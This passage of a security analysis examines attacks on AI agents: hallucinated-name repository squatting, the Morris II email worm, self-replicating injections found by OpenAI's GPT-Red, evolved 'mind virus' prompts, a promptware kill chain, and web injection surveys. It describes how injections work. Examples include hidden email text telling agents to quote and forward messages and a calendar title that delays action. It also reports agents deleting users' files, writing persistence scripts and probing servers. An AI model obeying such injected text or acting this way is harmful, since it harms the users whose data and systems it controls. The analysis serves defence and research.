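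Spira and colleagues also never put hostile content on GitHub or ClawHub, so they didn't test whether the platforms would have caught it. ClawHub raised this objection when they reported the attack, citing its automated reviews and scans. That's a fair criticism of the overall rates. But the paper cites other research in which simple techniques got past such scanners, and a count of 824 malicious skills on ClawHub, so the scans clearly miss a lot.

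Most of the companies did not accept the attack as a flaw in their own product. GitHub replied that letting people create projects under available names is expected behaviour. Cursor and OpenClaw ruled the report out of scope, Google passed it to a product team, and Cline said it would consider warnings. Anthropic closed the report because it concerned hallucinations in other companies' applications. Each answer is defensible, but together they leave nobody responsible for preventing a user's agent from downloading an attacker's files.

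NanoClaw, which runs each agent in an isolated container, pointed out in response that the attacker's control never got out of the container. This protects the rest of the user's computer, but not whatever the user has delegated to the agent. NanoClaw itself assumes that anyone who can access an agent can take all the data the agent can reach.

ClawHub is considering reserving risky names and making assistants confirm a skill's identity before they install it. Spira and colleagues also suggest that GitHub forbid different owners from using the same project name. That seems impractical, because developers routinely copy a project under its original name to propose changes. Requiring agents to search before they download anything would be much less disruptive.

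### Morris II, an email worm in the laboratory

An attacker who relies on wrong names has to wait for each agent to make its own mistake, whereas with a worm, each hijacked agent would help to hijack the next. Three of the HalluSquatting researchers had already built such a worm for laboratory tests. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) named it Morris II after the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988.

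Morris II depends on a self-copying prompt, text that makes a model repeat the text in its own output. If $G$ is the model and $\parallel$ means that one piece of text follows another, the general form is

$$G(w \parallel x \parallel y) \rightarrow \text{payload} \parallel x$$

The prompt $x$ sits in a longer input, such as an email, with ordinary text $w$ before it and $y$ after it. The model's output contains a new copy of $x$ and a harmful payload, such as private data or spam. If another agent reads that output, the process can start again.

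Cohen and colleagues tried two ways of spreading a hostile prompt between AI email assistants. In the first, the assistant stores incoming mail in a database and looks up relevant messages whenever it drafts a reply (retrieval-augmented generation). A hostile email can stay in the database until the assistant retrieves it to answer a message on a related subject. The reply then carries the prompt and the user's private data to the next person. In the second, a prompt hidden in an image makes the assistant forward the message immediately. Neither method requires the recipient to click on anything.

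The researchers ran these tests on virtual machines, using their own emails and an email application they had written. A later version of the study used a larger dataset of 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose emails became public, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In one configuration, about one in five of the messages that assistants generated compromised a new assistant. This showed that such a worm is feasible, but nobody had seen one on a public email system.

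Cohen and colleagues also built a filter called the Virtual Donkey, which looks for output that is suspiciously similar to the input. It caught every worm message in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the harmless ones. At that rate, an assistant that writes 200 messages a day would trigger about three false alarms daily. While real email worms are rare or nonexistent, almost every alarm would be false, and users might start to ignore the alarms.

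Researchers have since moved from email assistants to agents that can change their own files. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack that takes lasting control of one agent in the OpenClaw ecosystem and then spreads through several more. The agent treats the attacker's instructions as legitimate coordination with other agents because it trusts everything in its context about equally.

### OpenAI's finding in simulated environments

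On 25 September 2026, OpenAI published a post titled "Self-replicating prompt injections exist". The discovery came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. The aim is to find and fix weaknesses before wider deployment (OpenAI, *GPT‑Red*, 2026).

In June, OpenAI was using GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 against attacks. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that an injection had to both achieve the attacker's goal and get the model to repeat the injection somewhere public, such as in an outgoing email. The model under attack worked in training environments that imitated email, calendars and similar services.

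In the simplest example, a user asked an agent to answer an email from a personal trainer's assistant and book a session. Hidden text in the email told the agent to reply in Spanish and quote the whole message at the end, supposedly to help a scheduling system. The agent did both, so its reply carried the same hidden instructions to the next reader. The request to quote the message looks like an ordinary office rule, with no mention of spreading the instructions.

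Other attacks did more damage within the simulation. A false system warning in a dataset led an agent to delete a folder of reports and copy the attack into a file. In a longer attack, a series of Slack messages gradually drew the agent away from the user's task. That agent used GPT-5.5, while those in the email and file examples used smaller models based on GPT-5.4-mini.

Cross (2026) points out in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that the examples show one agent copying an injection, not a chain of agents infecting each other. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulated tools and no sign of such attacks in real incidents. The examples also don't show how often an ordinary attacker would succeed, because GPT-Red is a strong attacker trained to find weaknesses.

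Morris II had used much the same type of attack in 2024, so it's a stretch to call the attack new, though Cross reports that OpenAI published the finding for that reason. The finding does show that much newer models were still vulnerable, including some that could use many more tools than an email assistant. OpenAI has made self-copying one of the goals that GPT-Red pursues in training, so that future models learn to resist it.

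### Mind viruses

The most detailed measurements of spread from agent to agent come from *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, August 2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the Swiss university EPFL. It studies ideas or goals that make an agent pass them on. The researchers created these with a simple form of artificial evolution, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the prompts that had spread best.

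In one experiment, six agents worked together on a coding project. The researchers gave one of them a prompt that promoted an ideology and allowed it only to message the others. They counted an agent as infected if its memory file clearly advocated the ideology at the end. A harmless enthusiasm for whales spread among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, which abandoned their coding tasks to design software for translating whale calls. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

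Some of the Gemini agents that adopted AI supremacy wrote scripts to keep the ideology going after a restart. In one of 20 trials, an agent also probed the settings of the cloud server it was running on. But most of the spread came directly from the first infected agent. When that agent could reach only one other, which then had to infect the rest, the ideologies usually spread no further.

Another experiment tested longer chains of infection. Two agents exchanged messages for ten turns each, and if the second became infected, it met a new agent in the next round. The researchers erased each agent's conversation between rounds, so a mind virus could survive only in the agent's files. As in OpenClaw, these included a "soul" file, which the agent could edit and the software loaded into the agent's instructions at the start of every session.

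For this experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues evolved prompts that made agents take specific actions, such as advertising a cryptocurrency, deleting a user's files or installing software from an unknown source. The file-deleting prompt described the user's files as rubbish left behind by someone else. The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) describes Haiku 4.5 agents deleting a home directory that contained credentials and a software project. A prompt for stealing secrets never spread on Haiku 4.5 but had some success on Gemini 3 Flash.

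The place where an agent stored the prompt made a big difference. Agents with the prompt in their soul file infected the next agent in 55% of attempts, compared with 17% for those that had saved it in an ordinary file. The second group usually failed because the agent never mentioned the prompt in its next session. Since 88% of the attempts came from agents with an infected soul file, the average success rate was

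$$p = 0.88 \times 0.55 + 0.12 \times 0.17 \approx 0.50$$

According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, the number of infections grows rapidly only if each infected agent meets, on average, more than $1/p$ others, where $p$ is the probability that a contact succeeds. If $p$ is 0.50, that means more than two others.

### A one-paragraph warning

The researchers then added one paragraph to the uninfected agents' soul files. In it, they warned that some agents carried self-spreading ideas or goals, and told the agents to refuse any request that asked them both to do something and to pass the request on. This cut the spread to near zero. Some of the warned agents persuaded an infected one to remove the prompt from its own file.

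Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether an attacker could get around the warning by evolving new prompts against it for 15 generations. None of the more than 150 candidates spread beyond one agent. The warning probably works so well because it taught agents to recognise explicit instructions to copy a prompt, which the prompts in this study needed in order to keep spreading. When a prompt lacked these instructions, agents gradually reworded the message, lost its original content or forgot to pass it on.

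They ran this test only on Haiku 4.5, and their method of evolving prompts was fairly basic. They accept that an attacker might combine a mind virus with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its rules. The email in OpenAI's example might also be harder to recognise, because it asked only for a full quotation and didn't tell the agent to recruit anyone. Nobody has published a test of the warning against that kind of prompt.

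The warning would also do little against HalluSquatting. A false project doesn't ask an agent to pass anything on, so the agent would have no reason to see it as a mind virus. A company that wants to prevent both attacks needs to have its agents search before each download and to warn them about self-copying prompts.

### From a laboratory rate to spread in the world

A laboratory rate applies to an agent that has already met the attack under the conditions the researchers chose. For HalluSquatting, the number of recruited agents $N$ would be roughly

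$$N = R \times f \times e$$

where $R$ is the number of requests for the project that don't name its owner, $f$ is the share that lead to the attacker's copy, and $e$ is the share of those in which the agent obeys. Spira and colleagues measured $f$ and $e$ but not $R$. If 1,000 people asked for LibrePods in this way and all used Cursor with Sonnet 4.5, the measured rates would give about 250 recruits. Real users have different assistants and models, and GitHub might remove the false project after the first complaint. One recruit doesn't produce another, so removal would stop the growth, although agents that were already hijacked would stay hijacked.

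A self-copying prompt can grow much faster, but only if it keeps reaching susceptible agents. The chain experiment paired every infected agent with another that ran the same model and had little else to do. If only one in ten of the agents that an infected agent met were susceptible, the average success rate would fall from 0.50 to 0.05. For the prompt to keep spreading, each infected agent would then have to meet more than 20 others before someone cleaned it up.

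Even the one-in-five rate from the Morris II tests would be enough for an infection to grow if each infected assistant wrote to more than five others that were equally vulnerable. Email assistants might reach that many, because one mailbox can send dozens of messages a day. But most recipients would probably use a different assistant or none at all. The danger would increase if one email provider gave the same assistant to all its customers and let it send replies without approval.

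Differences between models also slow the spread. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on a mind virus even when the researchers put it in Sonnet's own soul file, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant. Newer or stronger models aren't necessarily safer, since GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku 4.5 in the chain experiment. The researchers tailored most of their prompts to Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A prompt tailored to another model might work better against it, but an attacker on the open internet wouldn't know which model the next agent uses.

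When Papadopoulos and colleagues replaced direct messages with a simulated social network, their method no longer produced a successful mind virus. The agents trusted posts from strangers less, and unrelated posts diluted the message. The researchers achieved moderate spread on Gemini 3 Flash only by adding conventional malware that overwrote the agent's soul file, so the attack no longer depended on persuading the agent to copy anything.

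They also looked for mind viruses on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents. In posts collected up to 18 March 2026, they found about 2,000 that seemed designed to spread, from around 400 authors. One campaign asked agents to post in a particular forum, repeat the invitation in future posts and save the rule in their memory. Seven accounts that posted at regular intervals produced most of the activity. Some other agents followed the instructions, but they soon stopped after the seven did. A mock religion lasted slightly longer, perhaps because humans were interested in it. They found no clear example of a message spreading from agent to agent by itself, though their search relied on keywords and could have missed subtler cases.

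Attackers may also have little reason to use self-copying prompts at present. Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that hijacking one agent in a team of coding agents is often enough to control the machine they share. On a social network, an attacker can flood the site with automated posts instead.

The attacks could also be more effective than they looked in the laboratory. The agents had little time to act and few connections to outside services, and the researchers didn't try the best available jailbreaks. A criminal group could spend longer on one target and keep adjusting its prompt.

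A company with many specialised agents might be a more realistic target than the open internet. Its agents probably run the same few models, trust each other's messages and talk to each other all day. If only one agent reads email from outside and another, several steps away, can make payments, a self-copying prompt might be the attacker's only way to get from one to the other. If the prompt spread, the company would have to reset most of the infected agents at the same time, because any it missed could reinfect the others.

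## The attack pattern the cases share

In nearly all of the cases, from a stolen Salesforce token to a hijacked email assistant, the attacker used permission that somebody had already given to software. Often the first theft also gave the attacker credentials for other systems.

Security teams often describe an attack as a kill chain, a series of stages that defenders can try to interrupt. In 2011, the US arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin published a well-known version for attacks on computer networks. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Nassi, Schneier and Brodt, January 2026) adapts it to attacks that work through prompts.

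### The seven stages

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) list seven stages in the 10 February revision of their paper, up from five in the first version. The revision treats reconnaissance and command and control as separate stages. The last column below totals the stages they found in 36 studies and incidents.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Attacks out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Gets hostile text, an image or a recording into the model's context | 36 |
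| Privilege escalation | Gets the model to do something it would normally refuse | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | Uses the model to find out which files, tools and services it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | Puts the instructions where the application may load them again | 17 |
| Command and control | Makes the application keep fetching new instructions from the internet | 2 |
| Lateral movement | Spreads to other agents, applications or users | 11 |
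| Actions on objective | Achieves the goal, such as stealing data or running code | 36 |

An attacker can skip some of these stages. For example, if the hostile text contains a request the model would carry out anyway, the attacker doesn't need to overcome a refusal. But command and control requires persistence, because the application must retain the attacker's instructions to keep fetching new ones.

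In a Lawfare article with the same main title, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) illustrate the model with a demonstration against Google's assistant. The researchers put hostile instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked about upcoming meetings, the assistant read the title, which contained an instruction to wait for an everyday word such as "thanks" before acting. This delay bypassed a safeguard limiting what the assistant could do straight after reading untrusted text. The assistant then opened Zoom and streamed video of the user. The invitation stayed in the calendar (persistence), and the attack moved from the assistant to Zoom (lateral movement). The attack therefore covered five stages, without reconnaissance or command and control.

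### What the stage counts show

The paper gives different totals for attacks with four or more stages. The abstract gives at least 21, while the introduction gives 15, which is the number from 2025 and early 2026 alone. The detailed coding in the revised version gives 22, of which 13 had four stages and nine had five. No attack had more than five stages.

The counts only weakly support Nassi and colleagues' conclusion that attacks have developed from simple exploits into multi-step campaigns. Almost every attack has an entry, a way past the model's restrictions and a result, so a four-stage attack usually adds only one stage to these three. That extra stage is often persistence. In nine of the 17 attacks with persistence, this meant only that the hostile text stayed in an email, document or similar item that the application might look up again.

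The share of attacks with four or more stages rose from none of three in 2023 to seven of 12 in 2024 (58%) and 15 of 21 in 2025 and early 2026 (71%). With so few attacks, the difference between the last two periods could easily be chance. Most of the 36 were also demonstrations by researchers, who have good reason to publish something more elaborate than the previous paper, so the counts are better evidence of what is possible than of what criminals do.

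The two attacks with command and control were demonstrations against ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. In several others, the attacker used a prompt to run code and then installed ordinary malware that connected directly to a control server, so the attacker no longer needed the model.

### The cases side by side

The table below compares the main cases by how the attacker got in, whose permission they used and whether they had to deceive a model.

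| Case | Way in | Permission borrowed | Was a model deceived? | Means of spreading | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | Malware on an engineer's computer | Deployment token and wallet-signing service | Unknown | Two more engineers' computers, with the help of an internal AI tool | Steal cryptocurrency |
| Salesloft Drift | Tokens stolen from a supplier | Customers' Salesforce and email access | No | One supplier held tokens for hundreds of customers | Steal data and credentials |
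| Vercel | Token stolen from Context.ai | An employee's Google account | No | From a supplier to its user's employer | Steal customers' credentials |
| Malicious n8n add-ons | False connector | Google Ads accounts | No | Package downloads | Steal tokens |
| postmark-mcp | Altered update | Sending email | No | Package downloads | Copy emails |
| GlassWorm | Malicious editor extensions | The editor's access to the computer | No | Stolen publishing tokens and imitation extensions | Steal credentials and cryptocurrency |
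| AGENTS.md in Downloads | Planted instruction file | A coding agent's access to the computer | Yes | None known | Install a malicious package |
| Cline | Probably an issue title | Publishing token | Probably | A malicious release | Install another AI agent |
| Trivy | Pull request that ran code | Service account's token | Not to get in | Malicious releases and moved version tags | Steal credentials |
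| WhatsApp (demonstration) | Altered tool description | Reading and sending messages | Yes | None | Copy conversations |
| Agentjacking (demonstration) | False error report | A coding agent's access to the computer | Yes | None | Run code |
| HalluSquatting (experiment) | Project under an account name that models invent | A coding agent's tools | Yes | Other agents make the same mistake | Run code or send out data |
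| Morris II (experiment) | Email | An assistant's access to a mailbox | Yes | Replies that contain the prompt | Steal data or send spam |

All four demonstrations and experiments relied on deceiving a model. Of the nine real attacks, only the one using a planted instruction file certainly did, and security software stopped it before it did any harm. The Cline attack probably did too. In the largest known thefts of data and credentials, the attackers used stolen tokens or altered code.

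Researchers choose to demonstrate new attacks, so their work concentrates on AI, but there is much better evidence of damage from stolen tokens and altered code than from deceived models. This doesn't prove that criminals rarely deceive models, because a company may never discover that a hostile email influenced its agent.

### Where the promptware model fits badly

Nassi and colleagues define promptware as input that exploits a language model to misuse the application's permissions. Token theft involves no prompt, so it falls outside their model. The first two stages of the model don't apply to the Drift attack, but most of the later ones describe it quite well, from exploring customers' accounts to looking for credentials to other systems. An ordinary kill chain for network attacks would describe the attack better.

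The privilege escalation stage is also a poor fit for some attacks that do use prompts. The issue title in the Cline demonstration and the planted AGENTS.md file both contained ordinary-looking requests to install software. These requests were dangerous because of the permission the agent already had, and neither needed to override the model's safety rules.

The malicious Trivy extension reversed this order by running ordinary code first, which then prompted the AI assistants. A defender who expected the prompt to come first would have started the investigation at too late a point in the attack.

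The model is most useful for an agent that reads untrusted text, remembers it and can contact other agents. A company could go through the stages to work out how far a hostile email would get. The same exercise would miss the main risk for a supplier that stores customers' tokens.

### How common is indirect prompt injection?

The public web is the easiest place to count injections. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched 1.2 billion web addresses in an October 2025 archive for almost 4,000 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". After manual checks, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Searches with two other services raised the total to about 15,400, but those searches targeted pages that contained the phrases, so their results can't be used to estimate how common injections are.

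Site operators placed 81% of the injections in the archive. Only 1.8% were in comments and other user contributions. The most common template was an instruction for AI systems to return random numbers, presumably to hinder programs that copy the site. Other injections were meant to promote a business, protect content or test whether a visitor was a bot.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested 13 models on summarising pages that contained injections. The highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the input preserved the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. These rates are far below the 85% that Tenet reported for agentjacking, but Tenet wrote its false error reports for one task, while most of the web injections were crude.

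A search for known phrases would miss a carefully disguised attack like the planted AGENTS.md file, so the study probably undercounts serious attacks while including many injections that would do little harm.

The motive behind an injection doesn't settle whether it is harmful. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported in December that the company had sent agents prompts asking for local data and their operating instructions, which a thief might well ask for too. Alibaba Cloud said the prompts were part of its measures against abuse and that it would stop sending them.

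Google searched versions of the same public archive and found mainly pranks and attempts to promote websites or keep AI agents away. It found a few injections aimed at stealing data, none of them advanced. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the number of pages, so the absolute increase may be small. The archive leaves out most social media.

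Security vendors have found some attacks with clearer criminal aims. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported in July that Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint, another vendor, found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. Website owners could also have copied a popular text from each other. In the study by Khodayari and colleagues, 54 templates accounted for 95% of all injections, including many with no criminal purpose.

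The highest figure comes from Check Point, which sells security products, including protection for AI systems. Its *AI Security Report 2026* (Check Point Research, 2026) says that detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts the company observed in May, while detections of short ones stayed roughly stable. Check Point treats long prompts as a sign of indirect injection because agents' prompts often include whole web pages, documents and tool results.

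This is indirect evidence, since a prompt can be long for other reasons, such as someone pasting a long jailbreak into a chatbot or a company testing its own defences. False alarms could also inflate the May figure. If Check Point's detector wrongly flagged just 0.5% of harmless long prompts, these errors would account for about half of it. Check Point doesn't give its error rate in the discussion of this increase.

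Check Point's rate is more than a thousand times the share of web pages with an injection, but the two figures measure different things. Agents never read most web pages, and they also read email, bug reports and private documents that a web archive doesn't contain. The fivefold rise is good reason to think attempts are increasing, but neither it nor the web scans show how many succeeded.

### Is promptware a new class of malware?

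In the first version of their paper, Nassi and colleagues called promptware "a distinct class of malware". The revised version describes it more narrowly, as a new class of "malware execution mechanism". Attackers have stolen mailboxes before, but one who does it with an English sentence in an email doesn't need malicious code or a conventional software bug.

The UK's NCSC seems to take the opposite view in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026. The agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It found them faster and cheaper than attacks by people without AI tools, but wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Its chief executive had made a similar point three weeks earlier (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks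 in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC also expects AI to make attackers more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

However, the November judgement covers a much wider set of attacks. It is mainly about criminals and states that use their own AI agents to find ordinary weaknesses, such as forgotten keys and unprotected services, in victims' systems, and the victims may not use AI at all. Hijacking the victim's agent is a different kind of attack, and the NCSC's December 2025 warning that prompt injection is not SQL injection supports treating it separately.

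The NCSC's view of attackers' tools is also changing quickly. On 1 December, a week after the judgement, it described new test results as "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which contained no planted flaw. These results again concern AI as the attacker.

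Most of the real attacks in the table used techniques that existed before AI agents. The attackers stole tokens, published false packages or exploited badly configured pipelines. Even Check Point Research, which argues that AI has gone from assisting attackers to running their operations, says in its full report that the techniques are mostly familiar.

The narrower claim by Nassi and colleagues is convincing, because attackers can now do with text what used to require code. But agents misuse their permissions in the way Hardy described in 1988 as the confused deputy problem, and there is little evidence so far that prompts alone have caused losses on the scale of the Drift or Trivy attacks. The case for a separate class of malware would be much stronger if criminals used prompts to keep control of many agents for weeks, or to spread from one company's agents to another's.

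## How detection differs from detecting a malware botnet

A botnet's owner can control many computers for months, and defenders have long experience of detecting this. The owner needs malicious software on every computer and a command and control channel to direct it, and the computers eventually do something harmful together, such as sending spam. Any of these can reveal the botnet. A hijacked agent or integration may show none of these signs, because it can use valid tokens, run genuine software and contact only services the company trusts.

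### File signatures

A file signature is a pattern, such as a particular sequence of bytes, that identifies a known malicious file. Antivirus software compares the files on a computer with a long list of these patterns. Somebody has to catch and analyse a copy of the malware before its signature can be added to the list. The malware on the Binance engineer's computer was too new for security products to recognise. Signatures also go out of date. Vectra AI's *Botnet detection techniques* cites the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus, which saw one popular program for controlling compromised machines overtake another within six months.

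An attacker who replays a stolen token puts no file on the victim's computers for a scanner to check, and a hostile email to an agent is only text. Malware signatures become useful if the attacker gets the agent to install something already known to be malicious, like the package named in the planted AGENTS.md file.

### Regular contact with a control server

Most firewalls block incoming connections, so an infected computer normally contacts the control server repeatedly to fetch commands. Security researchers call this repeated contact a beacon. Attackers can vary the interval between contacts to hide the pattern. According to Vectra AI, this defeats a simple search for equal gaps, but frequency analysis, which looks for rhythms across the whole record, can still find a beacon that keeps recurring. Vectra AI considers this regularity the most botnet-specific signal on a network.

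Regular contact with a server is much weaker evidence of compromise in an integration, because most integrations contact other services on a schedule. An n8n workflow that fetches sales figures every morning runs regularly and is harmless. And when an attacker replays a token, the attacker's traffic doesn't cross the victim's network. The Drift attacker's computers connected directly to Salesforce, so even a flawless beacon detector at Cloudflare would have had no connections from them to analyse.

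An agent steered by an attacker doesn't need a control server, because its instructions can arrive in an email. In the two promptware demonstrations that used command and control, the application did keep fetching new instructions. But if the agent runs in its provider's cloud, those requests leave from the provider's network, and only the provider can check them for regular timing.

### Odd domain lookups

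Before a computer can contact a server by name, it has to look up the server's address in the domain name system (DNS). Some malware generates a long list of random-looking names and tries them until it finds one that the attacker has registered. One measure of how random a name looks is its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the fraction of the name's characters that are character $i$. "google" has an entropy of about 1.9 bits, while a name of ten different characters has 3.3. Defenders also look for names whose addresses change unusually often. Vectra AI calls DNS the richest source of signals but warns that all of these patterns also occur in content delivery networks, which are legitimate services that deliver websites from many computers at once.

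A hijacked mail assistant can steal mail without looking up an unusual address. The postmark-mcp server, for example, sent its unwanted copies through Postmark, the mail service it normally used. Unusual lookups are a better signal of altered code that sends data straight to the attacker, as in the tj-actions attack. A new server is easy to spot in a build pipeline, which does much the same job every time and contacts a fairly stable set of servers, but harder to spot in an AI agent that searches the web and contacts new servers all day.

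### Grouping similar traffic

Defenders can also look for computers that behave alike, without knowing anything about the malware. *BotMiner* (Gu, Perdisci and colleagues, 2008) grouped computers by their communication patterns and, separately, by their malicious activity. A computer that shared both with others was probably part of a botnet. *BotMiner* detected botnets with several designs, including ones without a central server, and reported a very low false alarm rate.

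*CoCoSpot*, a study from about 2012, gives precise figures for a method that recognises control traffic even when it is encrypted. The researchers recorded the type of connection, differences in how messages were encoded and the sequence of message lengths. They then grouped similar connections, using the average distance between the members of two groups $A$ and $B$:

$$d(A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{b \in B} d(a,b)$$

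The method starts with each connection in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. In tests on more than 87,000 control connections from over 20 botnets, it recognised more than 88% of the connections, with a false alarm rate below 0.1%.

Even that rate can produce too many alarms. Suppose a company's network carries a million connections a day and 100 of them are control traffic. The method would detect 88 of these, but a false alarm rate of 0.1% would add about 1,000 harmless connections, so the share of alarms that were real would be

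$$\frac{88}{88 + 1{,}000} \approx 8\%$$

Vectra AI makes the same point with a rate of 1.53%, which would mean about 15,300 false alarms a day on this network.

A company's AI agents can look like a botnet when nothing is wrong. Fifty agents that send similar requests to the same AI provider all day would meet *BotMiner*'s first condition, similar communication patterns. The second condition, similar malicious activity, is harder to check because an email that a hijacked agent sends to an attacker may look much like one it sends to a customer.

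Grouping is more promising at the service that receives the requests. Salesforce received requests made with the stolen Drift tokens of many customers. An unfamiliar server using tokens from dozens of them within a few days would be a strong sign of theft, and no single customer could have seen that pattern. It isn't public whether Salesforce or Salesloft discovered the theft this way.

### Decoys and seized servers

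Botnets that scan the internet for vulnerable machines also find researchers' decoys, as Zerobot did when it found Akamai's decoy n8n servers. Decoys work against attackers who scan for AI services too. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three operators who hijacked the company's decoy AI models between March and May 2026. Two used automated hacking frameworks, and the third ran a Codex agent with instructions to suppress its refusals.

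Decoys are less useful against an attacker who writes to one chosen person's agent, because that attacker has no reason to contact a decoy. A company can still plant decoy credentials, such as an AWS key that no employee would use, in a support ticket. The Drift attacker searched the stolen tickets for AWS keys, so a decoy key might have revealed the theft as soon as someone tried it.

Defenders who seize a botnet's control server can see which computers are infected, because the malware keeps contacting the server. The seizure also cuts the attacker off from those computers, although the malware stays on them. With stolen tokens, the victims' computers never contact the attacker, so seizing the attacker's server would not identify the victims in the same way. Investigators might find the tokens on it, but an attacker who had kept copies could still use them.

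### What providers and registries can do

Defenders have some advantages against stolen permissions that they lack against a botnet. The service where the theft takes place usually keeps an audit log of which app did what and from which address, and the attacker may not be able to change it. Cloudflare was able to reconstruct the theft even though the attacker had deleted the export job in Salesforce. Malware that controls a computer can often erase its traces there, as the Binance attackers did on Engineer B's machine.

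An audit log doesn't raise an alarm by itself, and Okta searched its own logs only after it learned of the Drift breach. A log also doesn't show whether an agent sent an email because the user asked it to or because a stranger's text prompted it.

The service also has a record of which accounts have granted access to an app, so it can revoke that access for every customer at once, as in the mass revocation of Drift's Salesforce tokens. A botnet's malware is harder to remove because it runs on thousands of privately owned computers. A package registry can likewise stop all further downloads of a malicious package, but it usually can't delete copies already installed.

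Revocation works only if the defender finds every credential. Cline deleted the wrong npm token, Aqua missed some of Trivy's credentials, and Checkmarx's attackers kept publishing with credentials from a cache. Revocation also doesn't bring back stolen data, which may contain keys to other systems, as Cloudflare's support tickets did.

A company that monitors only its own network therefore has a harder time detecting the use of stolen tokens than detecting a botnet, while the service that issued the tokens may have an easier time. Whether the company learns of the misuse depends largely on whether that service looks for it and tells its customers.

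### How long the attackers went unnoticed

The table below gives dwell times for the real attacks with enough public information. For altered software, dwell time starts at the malicious release unless otherwise noted.

| Case | First access or release | First known signal | Dwell time | How access ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | September 2026 | Internal alert about large transfers on 29 October | About 4 to 8 weeks | Binance removed the attackers' permissions, cancelled credentials and rebuilt systems |
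| Salesloft Drift | 22 March 2025 | Not public | About 5 months | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all Salesforce tokens; other connections took longer |
| Vercel | 17 February 2026, at Context.ai | Not public | At most 61 days | Mostly not public |
| Malicious n8n add-ons | Not public | Researchers noticed suspicious packages, most of them on 9 January 2026 | Unknown | npm removed most packages; victims had to revoke access at Google |
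| postmark-mcp | 17 September 2025 | Koi's analysis flagged changed behaviour | About a week | The author deleted the package; users had to uninstall it |
| GlassWorm, first wave | 17 October 2025 | Koi's analysis flagged abnormal behaviour | About a day | Open VSX removed the extensions and revoked publishing tokens |
| AGENTS.md in Downloads | Unknown | An agent tried to install a known malicious package | Unknown | Forever's software blocked the installation |
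| Cline | 17 February 2026 | StepSecurity flagged the release | About 14 minutes; perhaps two weeks from the token theft | Cline released a clean version and revoked the token |
| Trivy, February | 27 February 2026 | Probably the attacker's boast in the README | About 30 hours | Aqua replaced the token, but the attacker got back in |
| Trivy, March | 19 March 2026 | Unusually fast changes by a service account, and alerts at customers | Under 3 hours | Aqua removed the malicious versions and later reset all credentials |
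| European Commission | 19 March 2026 | Alerts about misuse of Amazon's interfaces and heavy traffic | 5 days | The Commission secured the stolen key and disabled the new ones |

The attacks through altered software usually came to light within a week of the malicious release. Security companies continuously scan public registries and can download and examine any suspicious package. The two longest known dwell times, at Salesloft and perhaps Vercel, involved tokens on a supplier's servers, which outsiders can't inspect.

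These figures depend on when the count starts. Drift's five months include the time the attacker spent in Salesloft's own systems, and the first known theft from a customer came only 12 days before the mass revocation. The attacker in the March Trivy incident seems to have kept access since February, so the dwell time would be about three weeks if counted from the original token theft.

Early detection also didn't always limit the damage. The altered Cline release and the malicious trivy-action both stayed available for hours after somebody detected them. The export at Cloudflare took three minutes, which left almost no time for a person to react to an alert, so a limit on how much data an integration can export would have helped more than faster investigation.

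The table can't show whether hijacked agents are harder to detect than botnets. The AGENTS.md attack is the only one that certainly depended on deceiving an agent, and its dwell time is unknown. The table also leaves out attacks that nobody has discovered.

### Malware that uses AI services

Some attackers combine AI services with an ordinary botnet or backdoor (a program that gives an attacker hidden access to a computer), so older detection signals still apply to part of the attack. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes a backdoor that used OpenAI's Assistants API to store or relay commands, which it then fetched and ran. Developers normally use this interface to build AI assistants.

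A company's firewall would have recorded connections to OpenAI instead of an unknown server, so a list of bad addresses would not have helped. But the attackers still needed malware on the victim's computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Assistants API Exploited in 'SesameOp' Backdoor* mentions web shells, which let an attacker run commands through a web server, and malicious libraries loaded into Microsoft's development tools. Microsoft's investigators discovered the backdoor in July 2025 while responding to an intrusion that had lasted several months.

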